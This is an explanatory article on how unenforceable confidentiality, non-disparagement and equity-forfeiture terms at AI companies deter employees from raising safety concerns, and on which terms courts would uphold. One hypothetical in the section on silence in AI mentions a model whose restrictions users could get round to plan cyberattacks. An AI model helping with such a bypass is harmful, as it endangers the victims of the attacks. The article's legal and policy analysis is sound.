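# How Unenforceable Contract Terms Deter AI Employees from Disclosing Safety Concerns

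## What is an unenforceable contract term, and how can one silence anybody?

An unenforceable contract term is a signed promise that a court would refuse to uphold. Such terms are common in employment. An employer may ask a worker to promise not to join a rival in a state that voids such promises, or may write a confidentiality clause so broad that it covers reporting fraud to the government. If the worker broke either promise and the employer sued, the employer would probably lose. Yet many workers keep these promises, and researchers have measured how often, mostly by studying noncompete agreements.

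The issue reached AI in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was pressing departing employees to promise secrecy and not to criticise the company, or lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms. As Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, this did not change the law, and any other AI company remained free to propose similar terms.

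### How a signed promise can lack legal force

Courts ordinarily hold adults to what they sign, including clauses they never read. The relevant exceptions are based on public policy, statute, and the rule that a contract must be an exchange.

A promise offends public policy when keeping it would do too much harm, often to people outside the bargain. The oldest examples are restraints on trade. English judges were refusing to enforce them by 1414, in a case where a dyer had promised not to practise his craft in one town for half a year. The modern test is milder. In a UK Supreme Court judgment, Lord Wilson (2020) wrote that a covenant within the restraint-of-trade doctrine is unenforceable unless it is reasonable. Many American states apply a similar test, weighing the employer's legitimate interests against the hardship to the worker and the injury to the public.

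Secrecy terms can also violate public policy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices fraud and anticompetitive conduct in the United States, has issued guidance that treats contract terms as unenforceable if they may impede its investigations. The Department of Labor takes the same view of terms that bar workers from reporting unlawful conduct to it. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes both positions. These are the agencies' interpretations of the law, and judges make the final decision.

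Sometimes a statute makes a whole type of term unenforceable. California, for example, voids almost every noncompete in an employment contract, however short or reasonable.

A promise also fails without "consideration", which is something new that the signer receives in return. Suppose an engineer resigns while owed a month's salary, and the employer will pay it only if the engineer signs a promise of lifelong silence. The engineer was already entitled to that money, so the employer has given nothing for the promise. A small extra payment would probably fix this problem, since courts seldom ask whether the amount was fair. Courts disagree about whether continued employment is enough consideration when a worker signs midway through a job.

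Some unenforceable terms are void altogether, while others are valid in general but cannot be enforced against a particular report. A California noncompete is void, so the employer cannot use it against anybody. A secrecy promise is usually valid, but whether a company can enforce it depends on what the worker discloses and to whom, even though the wording in the contract is the same in every case. If an engineer at an AI company has signed an ordinary secrecy promise and sends source code to a competitor, the company can sue and will probably win. If the engineer instead gives the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, evidence that the company lied to investors, SEC rules forbid the company from using the promise to stop the report. GAO notes that SEC guidance lists enforcing confidentiality agreements as an example of forbidden conduct. If the engineer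 tells a journalist about a dangerous model whose release breaks no law, it is often unsettled whether a court would enforce the promise.

### What workers sign

A *confidentiality agreement*, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, is a promise not to reveal an employer's non-public information. A short one might read, "Employee shall not disclose any non-public information about the Company to any person outside it." Companies have good reasons for wanting this, above all to protect trade secrets. But an NDA can be too broad. *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) quotes an agreement in which the Weinstein Company, a film producer, claimed secrecy for the "personal, social, or business activities" of its executives. The paper puts the share of US workers under an NDA or something similar at between 33% and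 57%, and at 73% in computing and mathematical jobs. The range is wide partly because the existence of some NDAs is itself confidential under their terms.

A *non-disparagement agreement* is a promise not to criticise the employer. It might read, "Employee shall not make any statement that could harm the reputation of the Company or its officers." This covers opinions and even facts that anyone can look up. An employee can break the promise by saying something true, whereas truth would be a defence if the company sued for defamation. Much American writing, including GAO's study, uses "NDA" for both non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements. They should have separate names because the usual justification for secrecy, protecting trade secrets, does not justify a ban on criticism based on public information.

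A *noncompete* is a promise not to join or start a competing business for a time after leaving an employer: "For twelve months after departure, Employee shall not work for any developer of competing AI models." Noncompetes don't restrict speech, but they matter here because most of the evidence on how workers treat unenforceable terms concerns noncompetes, and because Google DeepMind, the London-based AI laboratory, has drawn complaints for using them.

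A *separation agreement* is a contract that an employer offers a departing employee, usually exchanging money or other benefits for promises and a waiver of legal claims. One might read: "In exchange for eight weeks' salary, Employee releases all claims against the Company and accepts Sections 5 to 7." Those sections may contain any of the promises above. Arnow-Richman and colleagues write that new hires usually receive confidentiality terms in a bundle of mandatory forms, and that severance agreements routinely include them again. Many of the terms have no end date.

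### Vested equity and tender offers

When an employee leaves, the employer's leverage depends on what it can withhold, which at an AI company is often equity. Companies commonly grant equity on a schedule over several years. The part an employee has already earned is *vested*, and someone who resigns would ordinarily expect to keep it.

Shares in a private company are harder to turn into money because they have no public market and the company can often block a sale. The usual way to sell them is through a *tender offer*, a sale that the company arranges for a limited time and opens only to people it admits. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, planned one in early 2026 at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn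 Valuation* adds that outside investors were to buy the shares and that only current and former staff with at least a year's service could sell.

OpenAI has used the same device repeatedly. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported on a sale by current and former employees to a group of investment firms. A further sale of about $7 billion, in which OpenAI itself bought the shares, was reported in August 2026. An article about that deal on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), describes company-run offers as the main way to get cash before a stock market listing, although some employees also find buyers on their own. OpenAI has now delayed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until then,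 a former employee with unsold shares has a strong reason to stay eligible for the next offer.

Anthropic's staff have been in a different position since the company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Compton (2026) cited reports putting the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages nearly $44 million each, though early staff presumably hold far more than recent hires. On the first day of trading, employees could sell no more than 10% of their shares (Dina, 2026). Once such limits lapse, a listed company can no longer exclude a former employee from the only available sale, but it can still sue, and the former employee now has more to lose.

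### Why nobody tests a term that everybody obeys

A judge usually rules on a contract term only after a worker has broken it, the employer has sued, and the two sides have failed to settle. If a worker stays quiet, there is no lawsuit, so the term remains in the contract and the next person to sign finds no ruling to suggest that it is unenforceable. An employer who suspects that the term is unenforceable has a reason not to sue, because everyone else who signed would learn this if the employer lost.

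Workers can seek a ruling in other ways, but few do. A worker can ask a court to declare a term void before breaking it, but that means paying lawyers to sue an employer before any dispute has arisen. A worker can also refuse to sign. *Sign This Agreement Not to Compete or You're Fired!* (Garrison and Stevens, 2003) describes a California employee who refused and lost the job. A jury awarded $1.2 million in damages for wrongful discharge. Refusing was still a considerable risk because, according to the paper, the law was only beginning to settle whether employees had a right to refuse an unenforceable noncompete.

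Lawyers call a clause that works by fear an *in terrorem* clause, from the Latin for "in order to frighten". They have long used the term for clauses in wills that disinherit any heir who goes to court over the estate. The law professor Harlan Blake brought it into the debate on noncompetes with a 1960 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. Blake argued that for every noncompete that reaches a court, thousands more influence employees who respect their contracts and competitors who fear legal trouble for hiring those employees. He based "thousands" on impression rather than a count, but his point does not depend on the number.

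The wider term for this is *chilling effect*, which means that people give up lawful speech or conduct because they fear the consequences. American judges made the phrase familiar in free-speech cases, where the threat came from the state, but a private contract can have the same effect. GAO interviewed six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers, and most of them thought that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs can discourage disclosures. Their specialists said that courts will probably not enforce the broadest wording, but that employees may not know this. Some also mentioned legal costs, which can begin before any dispute if a worker hires a lawyer to find out what the NDA permits.

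Ignorance of the law is therefore only part of the explanation. A worker may correctly believe that the employer would lose and still dread the lawsuit, an argument Bullock and Arnold make about AI companies in particular. Six interviews with organisations that GAO chose for their experience show that practitioners believe unenforceable terms deter workers, but not how large the effect is. Any study would have trouble measuring it, because people who decide to say nothing seldom leave a record of the decision.

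### Why silence matters in AI

In any industry, employees often learn of wrongdoing before regulators or the public do. The gap may be wider in AI, where, Bullock and Arnold argue, the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. Governments could learn about those risks in other ways, such as outside audits or incident reports, but when Bullock and Arnold wrote in June 2025, the United States required little of this.

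They offer a hypothetical case in which a company trains a model that outperforms its competitors. A routine safety test then reveals that a user could, with some effort, get around the model's restrictions and have it plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, and publicly misdescribes the test results. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but beforehand it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law.

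The employee who wants to report the test faces that uncertainty. A *protected disclosure* is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of what it says and who receives it, and the engineer's report may not qualify on either count. American whistleblower laws cover only certain industries or certain kinds of disclosure, according to GAO, and they generally require a report to the authorities, not to the press or the public. California's general whistleblower statute, the most important one for staff at the leading AI companies when Bullock and Arnold wrote, protects only reports that a law has been broken. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised the same problem in a 2024 open letter, calling for a "right to warn" and objecting that "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". A newer California law, SB 53, has since extended protection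 to some reports of critical risks from advanced AI.

Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law protecting disclosures might let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor without penalty. In AI, those secrets can include the model itself, so companies have a sound reason to ask for confidentiality. A single clause often contains both a legitimate promise and an unenforceable one.

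## What have AI companies asked their employees to sign?

AI companies rarely publish their contracts with staff. The public has learned about them from leaks, lawsuits and statements that companies made after leaks. The fullest record concerns OpenAI, because former employees gave its exit paperwork to Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the American news site Vox.

### OpenAI's exit documents

By May 2024, several researchers who worked on the safety of OpenAI's models had resigned, most with little explanation. On 17 May, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reported a likely reason for their silence. OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement with confidentiality terms and a non-disparagement clause that barred them from criticising the company for life. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*,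 signatories could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. People who had signed therefore could not explain their silence, and outsiders could not tell them apart from people who had left without complaints.

An employee who declined to sign the agreement, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity in OpenAI. In an extract reprinted by Futurism, a technology news site, Piper wrote that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

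Vox published some of the documents on 22 May. OpenAI's separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose their vested equity. Companies often ask for such a release in exchange for severance pay. But OpenAI's documents also included the lifelong ban on criticism, and in return the company offered only equity that the employee had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

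Some departing employees had much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox examined, OpenAI's offer expired after seven days. One of these employees asked for another week, and a company representative refused. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". The documents were long and complex, so a week left little time to find a lawyer, let alone negotiate. Most of the former employees gave in.

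The founding documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity also let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it had dismissed, at its "sole and absolute discretion". Under the same documents, OpenAI could decide who took part in tender offers.

OpenAI threatened to use the second power against at least one former employee. After he turned down the first agreement and hired a lawyer, the company stopped talking about cancelling his units and wrote instead that he would be ineligible for future tender offers if he did not sign. He would still own the equity but might be unable to sell it for years. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at that point and $852 billion by August 2026, so a stake held since 2024 could have grown about tenfold, before dilution by newly issued shares.

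Vox asked OpenAI whether it had excluded former employees from sales or planned to. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they now worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. The answer addressed the concerns of former employees who had joined a competitor, but not of those who had refused to sign.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

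Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement and expected to lose his equity as a result. The equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, according to the *New York Times*, and made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

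Refusing to sign left Kokotajlo free to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had accepted as an employee. He could say publicly that he no longer trusted the company, but if he had supported that judgment with internal test results or emails, OpenAI could have accused him of breaching that agreement.

Kokotajlo's case shows how much OpenAI's terms could cost a person, but not how a typical employee responded to them. Outsiders heard about him because he refused to sign, whereas anyone who signed and complied also kept the agreement secret.

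### The apology and the release

On 18 May, the day after Piper's first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on X. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said that it should never have been there and that he should have known about it but had not.

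The documents that Vox published four days later made this harder to believe. Altman's signature is on the holding company's founding documents, dated 10 April 2023, which include the forfeiture clauses. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed a separation letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the papers as a sign that Altman knew. They don't prove that, since chief executives sign long documents without reading them closely, but they show that the forfeiture terms were part of the company's formal structure and not a mistake by junior human resources staff. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before the news broke.

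After apologizing, OpenAI told former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the recipient had signed. This included people like Kokotajlo, who had signed nothing. OpenAI also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms, and told the press that it was removing them from its standard departure paperwork and releasing former employees from them.

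The release did not cover "mutual" agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Employees usually negotiate such terms individually, so the exception probably affected senior people more than others. OpenAI has not published how many people the exception left bound. Confidentiality agreements also stayed in force.

The memo also did not settle who could sell their shares. Former employees told Vox they were nervous because the founding documents gave the company so many ways to retaliate that giving up one was little comfort. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI had changed its share sale policy to treat current and former employees alike. On 1 August Altman wrote that in May the company had "voided" the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that allowed it to cancel vested equity. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that autumn, but it has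 not published all of its current employment and separation agreements.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers.

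The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles because whistleblower law did not cover risks that were not yet regulated, and the companies had strong financial reasons not to share what they knew. A company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

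A company gives up much more by accepting the fourth principle than the first. If it drops its non-disparagement terms, it loses only some control over its reputation. If it accepts the fourth principle, it gives up part of its protection for confidential information and lets employees judge when the other channels have failed. The letter tries to limit this by saying that employees should release no more than necessary and should use an adequate anonymous process where one exists.

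Some readers thought the accompanying accusations lacked detail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the press, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but later told the *New York Times* that it had tried an early version on some Bing users. Platformer suggested that the letter might explain the lack of detail, since the signatories were under agreements that stopped them from revealing more.

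That is plausible but hard to check, because a group with serious evidence and a binding confidentiality agreement would have written much the same letter as a group with general worries and no evidence. The terms therefore harm employees who do speak, since the public cannot judge a warning without the facts behind it. They may also harm a company with nothing to hide, because its former employees' silence no longer counts in its favour.

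### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements. The *Washington Post* published their seven-page letter on 13 July. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had broken the SEC's rule against impeding reports, which also covers private companies, in four ways.

1. Its non-disparagement terms had no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
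2. Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
3. The agreements were themselves confidential, although they contained the alleged violations. An employee who showed one to the SEC would have been breaking it.
4. Employees had to give up the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

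The second complaint matters most for someone with a safety concern. Suppose an engineer believes that OpenAI has misled its investors about the results of a dangerous-capability test. If the engineer must get the company's consent before contacting the authorities, the company will learn in advance that a report is planned, who is making it, and roughly what it contains. That can discourage the engineer from asking, even if the company would consent.

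The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure term, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it notify current and former employees of their right to report. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Both sides could be right, because a company can have a generous policy on its internal website and a restrictive clause in its contracts. A departing employee will probably look at the contract they signed when deciding what to do.

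No public record shows what the SEC did with the complaint. The agency usually neither confirms nor denies an investigation, so it may have taken no action, may have closed an inquiry without charges, or may still have one open. The whistleblowers also sent the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who responded by writing to Altman in August 2024 to ask about the company's agreements and by introducing a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025.

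### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

After the news about OpenAI led people to ask about its competitors, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on the discussion site LessWrong in July 2024. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. McCandlish added that people who had already signed were free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point. Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

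Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee who had moved to Google DeepMind and signed the "right to warn" letter, disputed the last point. He replied that his own agreement had very explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms. He added that Anthropic had since released him from it, and that McCandlish might not have known about it. Anthropic's agreements therefore resembled OpenAI's in being secret, but Anthropic did not threaten equity that people had already earned. A departing employee could refuse to sign and lose only the severance pay.

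Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company manages risks from its models. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic committed not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and not to stop anyone from revealing that such a clause exists. The commitment covers agreements with employees who leave in the future as well as past contracts. But Anthropic can amend the policy, and an employee would have difficulty suing over a breach of it. The company's full current contracts are not public.

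Less is known about Meta's terms for AI researchers, but the company has tried to enforce a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Meta, published a critical memoir called *Careless People*. Meta began arbitration, a private alternative to court, under a severance agreement she had signed in 2017. Within days an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company. The order was provisional, and Wynn-Williams testified before a Senate subcommittee the following month. Because she worked in policy rather than AI research, we can infer little from the case about what Meta's AI staff sign. But it gives employees with similar agreements a reason to think that a large technology company might enforce them.

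xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also gone to court over what a former employee signed. In August 2025 it sued an engineer whom it accused of copying trade secrets before accepting a job at OpenAI, and it relied partly on his confidentiality agreement. That is the ordinary use of such an agreement, and few critics of AI companies object to it. Whether xAI also asks its staff not to criticise it does not appear to be public.

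### Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism

Google DeepMind's contracts first drew complaints for limiting where people could work. Some of its noncompetes reportedly lasted a year, a long time to be away from a fast-changing field. In 2025 Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X that DeepMind employees contacted him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and noncompetes, and he urged people not to sign such contracts. Google replied that its employment contracts were in line with market standards, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*.

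The dispute over criticism began when Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind on 20 October 2026. She had joined the company in London as a research engineer in May 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She objected to Google's cloud computing contract with Israel, and then to an April 2026 agreement that let the Pentagon use Google's AI for classified work. She was one of more than 600 employees who had petitioned the chief executive against the Pentagon deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported her resignation the next day.

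Liguori then spoke to several news organisations, although she had signed a promise never to criticise Google. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she said she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but "being sued by Google is different". Google's parent company was worth around $3.5 trillion. In an interview for Ette Media, *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she encouraged other employees to speak too, and argued that the limits people perceive differ from the real ones.

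Her colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar terms. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of them joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some compared it with George Orwell's *1984*. The *Washington Post* reported the story on 3 November. Its reporters had reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026). The employees complained that the terms discouraged public discussion of a technology that was changing quickly and had large consequences.

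So many people had to check, which suggests that some had forgotten the clause or had never taken it in. The clause could not have been deterring employees who did not remember it. The publicity may therefore have strengthened its deterrent effect on some staff, even though it also led Google to promise not to use the clause.

In response, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the term against people who criticised it after leaving. A spokesperson also confirmed that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires. Google seems to have removed only the section that extended the ban beyond the end of employment, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), so new recruits may still have to avoid criticising the company while they work there. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes the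 change as removing the agreement from new contracts, but its account is less detailed.

Google also pointed out that staff can raise safety concerns through internal channels. Those channels are useful when managers lack information, but Liguori had already tried to persuade them. She had asked to discuss the Israeli contract at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She had also posted news articles about it in internal channels, and the company deleted those containing the word "genocide", saying its rules ban aggressive language.

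Employees with older contracts want Google to remove the term from those too. Google has not disclosed how many people the term binds.

### Is a promise not to enforce as good as deletion?

The A.V. Club repeats one DeepMind employee's argument to the *Post* for deleting the term: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." A large company might instead keep a term because amending thousands of contracts is tedious, or because its lawyers want to be able to use it in an extreme case. But the second reason is what worries the employees, because it means the company has not entirely given the term up.

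A promise not to enforce a contract term does not remove the employee's obligation. An employee who criticises Google after leaving would still be breaking a contract, and relying on the company's decision not to enforce it. Under the English law doctrine of promissory estoppel, a party that clearly promises not to insist on a contractual right can lose the power to enforce it against someone who has relied on the promise, if going back on it would be unfair. Someone who resigned and criticised Google this month would have a good argument that the company could not sue.

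The doctrine gives less protection to a researcher who is still at DeepMind and expects to leave in 2029. A company can usually withdraw this sort of promise for the future if it gives reasonable notice. New executives might do so, or might interpret the promise narrowly if the criticism is more damaging than the company expected in 2026. The researcher would also need evidence of what the executive said and to whom it applied, which is harder to get if the promise was made aloud at a staff meeting than if it was made in a letter.

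Deleting the term would avoid these problems and would not be difficult. Under English law, a company can use a deed, a formal signed document, to release people from an obligation without receiving anything in return. Google could send a one-page deed to every current and former employee who has the term. OpenAI did something similar in 2024, when it wrote to former employees individually. They did not have to rely on Altman's post, because each had a document to show to a lawyer, a journalist or a new employer.

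OpenAI's case also shows why people may discount a promise that covers only one kind of penalty. Altman's assurance that "vested equity is vested equity" covered cancellation of equity, but former employees noticed that the company could still have kept a critic out of share sales. Google's assurance concerns enforcement of the clause after people leave, and an employee could reasonably ask whether it covers every other way a company can penalise a critic, such as an unfavourable reference.

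A promise not to enforce a term has some value. A company can make one in a day and cover everybody at once, and breaking a public promise would bring bad press and make recruiting harder. Breese describes the announcement as good news for Liguori, who had spoken out before she knew whether Google would sue. A promise may work almost as well as deleting the term for people who trust the company, but the people most likely to criticise an employer in public are those who have stopped trusting it, and they have the least reason to rely on its promise. Nobody has yet measured whether DeepMind's leavers speak more freely than they did before November 2026.

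Current employees get little from either of Google's concessions. The promise applies to people who have left, and the new contracts lift the ban only when employment ends. A researcher who thinks the company is about to release a dangerous model would have to resign before criticising the decision in public, and would lose access to the information that prompted the concern.

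## Which of these terms would a court refuse to enforce?

A court's decision would depend mostly on what the employee disclosed and to whom. An employer can rarely use a contract to block a report of lawbreaking to a regulator. If an employee tells a newspaper about a dangerous model whose release breaks no law, a confidentiality or non-disparagement term may well be binding. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, see only "some chance" that, under existing state law, a company would lose a suit against a genuine whistleblower.

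California law matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. Google DeepMind's London staff come under UK law, which protects employees more in some respects.

### Contracts that hide wrongdoing

American judges often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. Under section 178, a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against enforcing it "clearly" outweighs the interest in enforcement. The court considers what the parties could fairly expect, how strongly statutes and earlier rulings support the policy, and how serious any misconduct was. Because of the word "clearly", the employer wins a close case.

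Employers have the weakest case for enforcing a secrecy promise when it hides a crime or fraud. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), the operators of an Oklahoma oil well hired a surveying firm, which promised to keep its results confidential. The survey showed that the well ended under a neighbour's land, and the firm told the neighbour. A federal appeals court refused, on public policy grounds, to make the firm pay for breaking its promise. The firm had told a private person rather than an official, so the public policy defence can sometimes cover disclosures outside government.

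The defence is stronger for reports to a government agency. In 1996 another appeals court considered settlements in which employees of the drug company Astra had promised not to assist with discrimination charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The court held that Astra could not use these promises to stop people from talking to the commission.

An employer may still fire an employee even if a court would refuse to enforce the contract. GAO notes that the FTC, for example, has no statutory power to protect informants from retaliation. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces the anti-retaliation rules in more than 20 statutes, which cover subjects such as nuclear plants, pipelines and food safety, but GAO's list of these statutes includes none specific to AI.

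Courts also look at how much an employee took. Mary Cafasso, who worked for the defence contractor General Dynamics, copied almost eleven gigabytes of company files while preparing a claim that it had defrauded the government. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, saw "some merit" in a public policy exception for whistleblowers. But it ruled against Cafasso on her confidentiality agreement because no such exception could cover copying so much. An AI engineer who gives an agency one test report is in a much better position than one who downloads a shared drive.

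An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law has less to rely on than one who reports illegal conduct. Judges look for public policy mainly in legislation, so the employee has little to cite if legislators have not regulated the risk.

### Equity that the employee had already earned

OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement had a different weakness, a lack of consideration. The company offered departing employees only their vested equity, which they had already earned, in return for a lifelong promise not to criticize it. On these facts, that promise should be unenforceable.

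OpenAI could have replied that employees received their equity subject to the holding company's founding documents, which allowed it to cancel vested equity in some circumstances. If those conditions were valid, the company was giving up a real power over the equity, which could count as consideration. A court would have to check what the original grant required. If employees only had to release legal claims, OpenAI had still offered nothing for the extra promise never to criticise it. OpenAI's argument would be stronger if employees had to sign whatever exit agreement the company chose, although a judge might find such an open-ended condition unfair. OpenAI dropped the terms before any known ruling on the point.

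Some courts are also more willing to let a company withhold a benefit than to order a person not to do something. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the Supreme Court of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, allowed a financial firm to withhold money from former partners who had joined competitors. The partners had agreed to this in advance, and the court did not ask whether the condition was reasonable, although it would have for an ordinary noncompete. A company could argue by analogy that it may cancel a critic's equity even if no court would order the critic to stay silent.

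California forbids employers to demand a release of claims in exchange for wages already due, though lawyers dispute whether equity counts as wages. An employee there could also plead duress by arguing that an improper threat left them no reasonable alternative to signing. Duress makes a contract voidable, not void, so it stands until the employee acts to undo it. An employee who waits for years or keeps the money may lose the right to undo it.

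None of this helps a person who received something new for signing. Under its old severance agreements, Anthropic paid employees for their promises, and a court would normally accept that payment as consideration.

### Statutes that protect reports of lawbreaking

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, bars employers from adopting or enforcing a policy that prevents employees from reporting a suspected violation of law to a government agency. It also covers reports to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to suspect a violation but does not have to be right.

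California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, also covers disclosures to the public, so an employee could rely on it after speaking to a newspaper. An employer may not require silence about unlawful acts in the workplace as a condition of employment, or include such a term in an ordinary separation agreement. The wording that employers must add to their contracts, quoted by Arnow-Richman and colleagues, preserves the right to discuss harassment, discrimination "or any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". It is less clear whether misleading investors about a safety test is an unlawful act "in the workplace". Companies may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts.

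California law voids any term in a contract made since 2019 that waives the right to testify about alleged crimes or sexual harassment when a court, an agency or the legislature has formally asked for the testimony. More generally, a private contract does not excuse anyone from obeying a valid subpoena. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic as well as Google and Meta, when they report suspected shareholder fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a manager. No agreement can waive that protection.

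Section 232.5 of the Labor Code bars employers from demanding silence about working conditions as a condition of employment, whether the employee is a manager or a junior engineer. The section does not protect the disclosure of trade secrets, and its effect on a severance agreement that the employee was free to refuse is uncertain.

Employees elsewhere in the United States may have fewer rights. Arnow-Richman and colleagues describe state law on NDAs as a patchwork, and warn that a company with staff in several states can choose the most lenient state's law to govern all its contracts. Most people who live and work in California can reject such a choice-of-law clause, unless their own lawyer helped negotiate it.

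### Workers' right to speak together

Federal labour law also protects ordinary employees, with or without a union, when they act together to improve their working conditions (section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935). The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) lists pay, benefits, safety, harassment and discrimination among the subjects they may discuss. They can also take complaints about these subjects to legislators or the press.

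The National Labor Relations Board, which applies the Act, extended this protection to severance agreements in its 2023 decision in *McLaren Macomb*. A Michigan hospital had offered severance pay to eleven workers it was laying off if they agreed not to disparage it or reveal the agreement's terms. The Board held that the hospital broke the law by offering terms this broad, whether or not anybody signed or the hospital ever tried to enforce them.

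The decision does not cover supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct others. A researcher who runs a team may be one. The Act also excludes managers who set company policy. At an AI company, these managers may know the most about why it released a model.

The Act does not protect every complaint about a product, either. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. If several engineers tell a reporter that their team is so understaffed that people work through the night and skip safety tests, they have a good claim to protection because they are complaining about their working conditions. They probably don't have one if they say only that the model is dangerous.

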